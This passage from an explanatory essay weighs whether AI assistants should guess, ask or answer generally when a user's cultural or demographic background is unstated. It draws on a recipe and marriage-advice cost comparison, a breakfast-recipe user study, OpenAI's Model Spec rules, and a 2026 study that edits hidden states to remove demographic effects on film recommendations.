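The other rows need a few more assumptions. The default recipe uses ounces, and the default marriage advice wouldn't suit 50% of women from the guessed society or 20% of others. Covering both possibilities adds clutter, with a penalty of 0.5 points for the recipe and 2 points for the marriage advice, which still has a 25% chance of being unsuitable. Asking a question carries a 1-point penalty and leaves no risk for the recipe and a 10% risk for the marriage advice.

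Guessing is the best option for the recipe, and giving both units is nearly as good. For the marriage, guessing is the worst option, and asking the user is much better than guessing or using the default.

More certainty about the user's background would hardly help with the marriage. If the model were 100% sure, the loss from guessing would fall to zero for the recipe but only to 60 for the marriage, because most women from that society still wouldn't want the tailored answer. For the same reason, "Where are you from?" would be a poor question to ask her. The model would learn much more about what she needs by asking, "What would happen to your children, your home and your family if you left?"

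Whether an assistant should act on an unstated background depends less on the type of question than on how much harm a wrong guess would do. Suppose a model is 80% sure which unit a user means, and asking carries a penalty of 1 point. Asking is worthwhile if the penalty for using the wrong unit is more than 5 points, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. For example, a blood sugar reading of 20 is dangerously low in mg/dL, the unit Americans use, and dangerously high in mmol/L, the unit the British use. Delay is dangerous too, so an assistant should immediately say what to do in either case and ask which unit the meter shows.

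These averages don't show which users get the wrong answers. If the model guesses from names, its one-in-five mistakes aren't spread evenly across users. An American with a French name may get measurements in grams every time, while most users never see a mistake.

### Do questions lead to better advice?

MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* describes a test in which GPT-4o played users based on the real breakfast habits of ten volunteers and chatted with six models that recommended recipes. Across 1,200 conversations, some of the Llama models asked better questions and gave more fitting recipes. Aya-8B improved only when the researchers told it to ask about the user's background.

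Seven of the volunteers then rated some of the conversations without knowing which model produced them. They ranked the models in much the same order as the model judge did, but they found the recipes repetitive and shallow, mostly clichés or small variations on a single dish. Good questions seem to help, but a model also needs to use the answers well.

This is only slight evidence of what users want. A few volunteers rated conversations about breakfast, and they did not choose between a guess, a question and a general answer. A better study would give people in several countries all three kinds of response to their own questions, including some about family and money. It should also tell them what the assistant had inferred, because people may like an answer that fits them until they learn that it was based on their name.

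### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI (2025) publishes rules for its models, called the Model Spec. The October 2025 version tells models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean the one in New York and mention the assumption, because the user can easily correct it. If a user wants a Valentine's card for their husband, the model should ask for details.

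In one example, a user on video, wearing traditional clothes, asks for dinner recipes. The model should ask which cuisines they like, and OpenAI calls recipes based on the outfit "presumptuous and potentially offensive". By the recipe calculation above, a wrong guess about dinner would do little harm, but that leaves out the insult of being judged by one's clothes.

If a model remembers that someone is a San Francisco Giants fan, OpenAI lets it use that to work out which "giants" they mean. In these examples, a preference the user has shown is a better basis for an assumption than the group they seem to belong to.

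OpenAI's fairness rule is stricter, and users and developers can't override it. A model should give a mathematical proof the same mark whether the student is Mike or Maria, and it shouldn't favour anyone because of a protected trait unless the law or the context requires it. Its example of an exception is an age restriction, which doesn't settle what to do about Karthik's parents.

When a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, OpenAI recommends that the model leave the decision to her and ask when her feelings began to change. This agrees with the result for the marriage. But OpenAI also tells models to assume by default that users' goals resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being". People in Chennai and Stockholm may disagree about what a reasonable son owes his parents, so this rule could bring back an Anglophone default.

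The rules describe what OpenAI intends, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully follow them yet. Its *Model Release Notes* list later updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do. The notes mention no change to the rules on cultural assumptions, though both updates included small unspecified edits.

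### Removing the effect inside the model

A developer who wants a model to ignore implied backgrounds could tell it to, or could change the model's internal states. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared these two methods in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, which studied how hints about race, gender and age affect film recommendations in five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

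To isolate the effect of the hints, GPT-4o wrote matched conversations for 50 scenarios. One version had a hint in each of the user's five messages, such as a Kwanzaa celebration to suggest that the user is Black. The other kept the same topics but replaced the hints with neutral details. In both, the user ended by asking for five films. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was White changed none of them significantly. Kantharuban and colleagues saw a similar pattern when users stated that they were White.

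Yan and colleagues then looked for the layers that carry the effect. They ran the neutral conversation, but in one layer they replaced the hidden state at the last position with the one from the conversation with hints. If p is the model's set of probabilities for the first word of its answer, the share of the effect that a layer reproduces is roughly

Share = 1 − D(p_replaced, p_hints) / D(p_neutral, p_hints)

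D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Chae and colleagues used to compare countries' answers. A share near 1 means that replacing this one state makes the model start its answer almost as it would if given the hints.

Yan and colleagues picked the ten highest-scoring layers for each model and type of hint, then measured how far the hints moved the hidden state in those layers. This distance often predicted how much the recommendations changed, with correlations of up to 0.87. But they fixed the number of layers at ten, so their choice of layers isn't evidence that the effect is confined to a small part of the model.

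To control the effect, they computed a direction v much as for a steering vector, from conversations with and without, say, the racial hints. While the model wrote its answer, they changed the hidden state h in a few layers:

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

This method subtracts the state's existing component along the direction instead of adding the direction. At α = 1, it removes that component exactly. At α = 5, the highest setting, it reverses the component and makes it four times as large, a much more drastic change than removal.

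The results varied greatly. These are some of the best and worst, in conversations that hinted at two characteristics. The figures are changes, in percentage points, in the share of films that GPT-4o associated with the targeted characteristic:

| Model and target | Told to ignore demographics | Hidden states changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, gender | +2.2 | −16.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, race | −4.9 | −13.0 |
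| Llama 3 8B, gender | −7.6 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, age | −7.3 | +1.8 |

The right-hand column uses whichever strength worked best, which favours the internal method. Even so, a plain instruction worked better for gender and age in Llama. The internal method significantly reduced the targeted films in seven of 18 combinations of model and target, and in only three of those seven, it did not affect the other characteristic. In one test on Qwen3 8B, for example, removing the effect of race also removed much of the effect of age.

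Accuracy on 500 exam questions in five subjects fell only slightly, by at most 0.6 percentage points at α = 1 and 2.8 at α = 5. But a model could do well on exams and still recommend worse films, and Yan and colleagues didn't ask anyone whether the new recommendations were good. They also didn't test nationality, religion or personal advice.

A more basic problem is that the direction may represent a subject as well as an identity. Someone who talks about Kwanzaa may want a film about a Black family, whatever their own race. Suppressing the direction to stop guesses about race could also stop the model from responding to an interest the user had shown. Some guesses are also worth keeping, since a child, as Yan and colleagues point out, may need age-appropriate films. They regard their method as a way to study models, not as a fairness tool ready for use.
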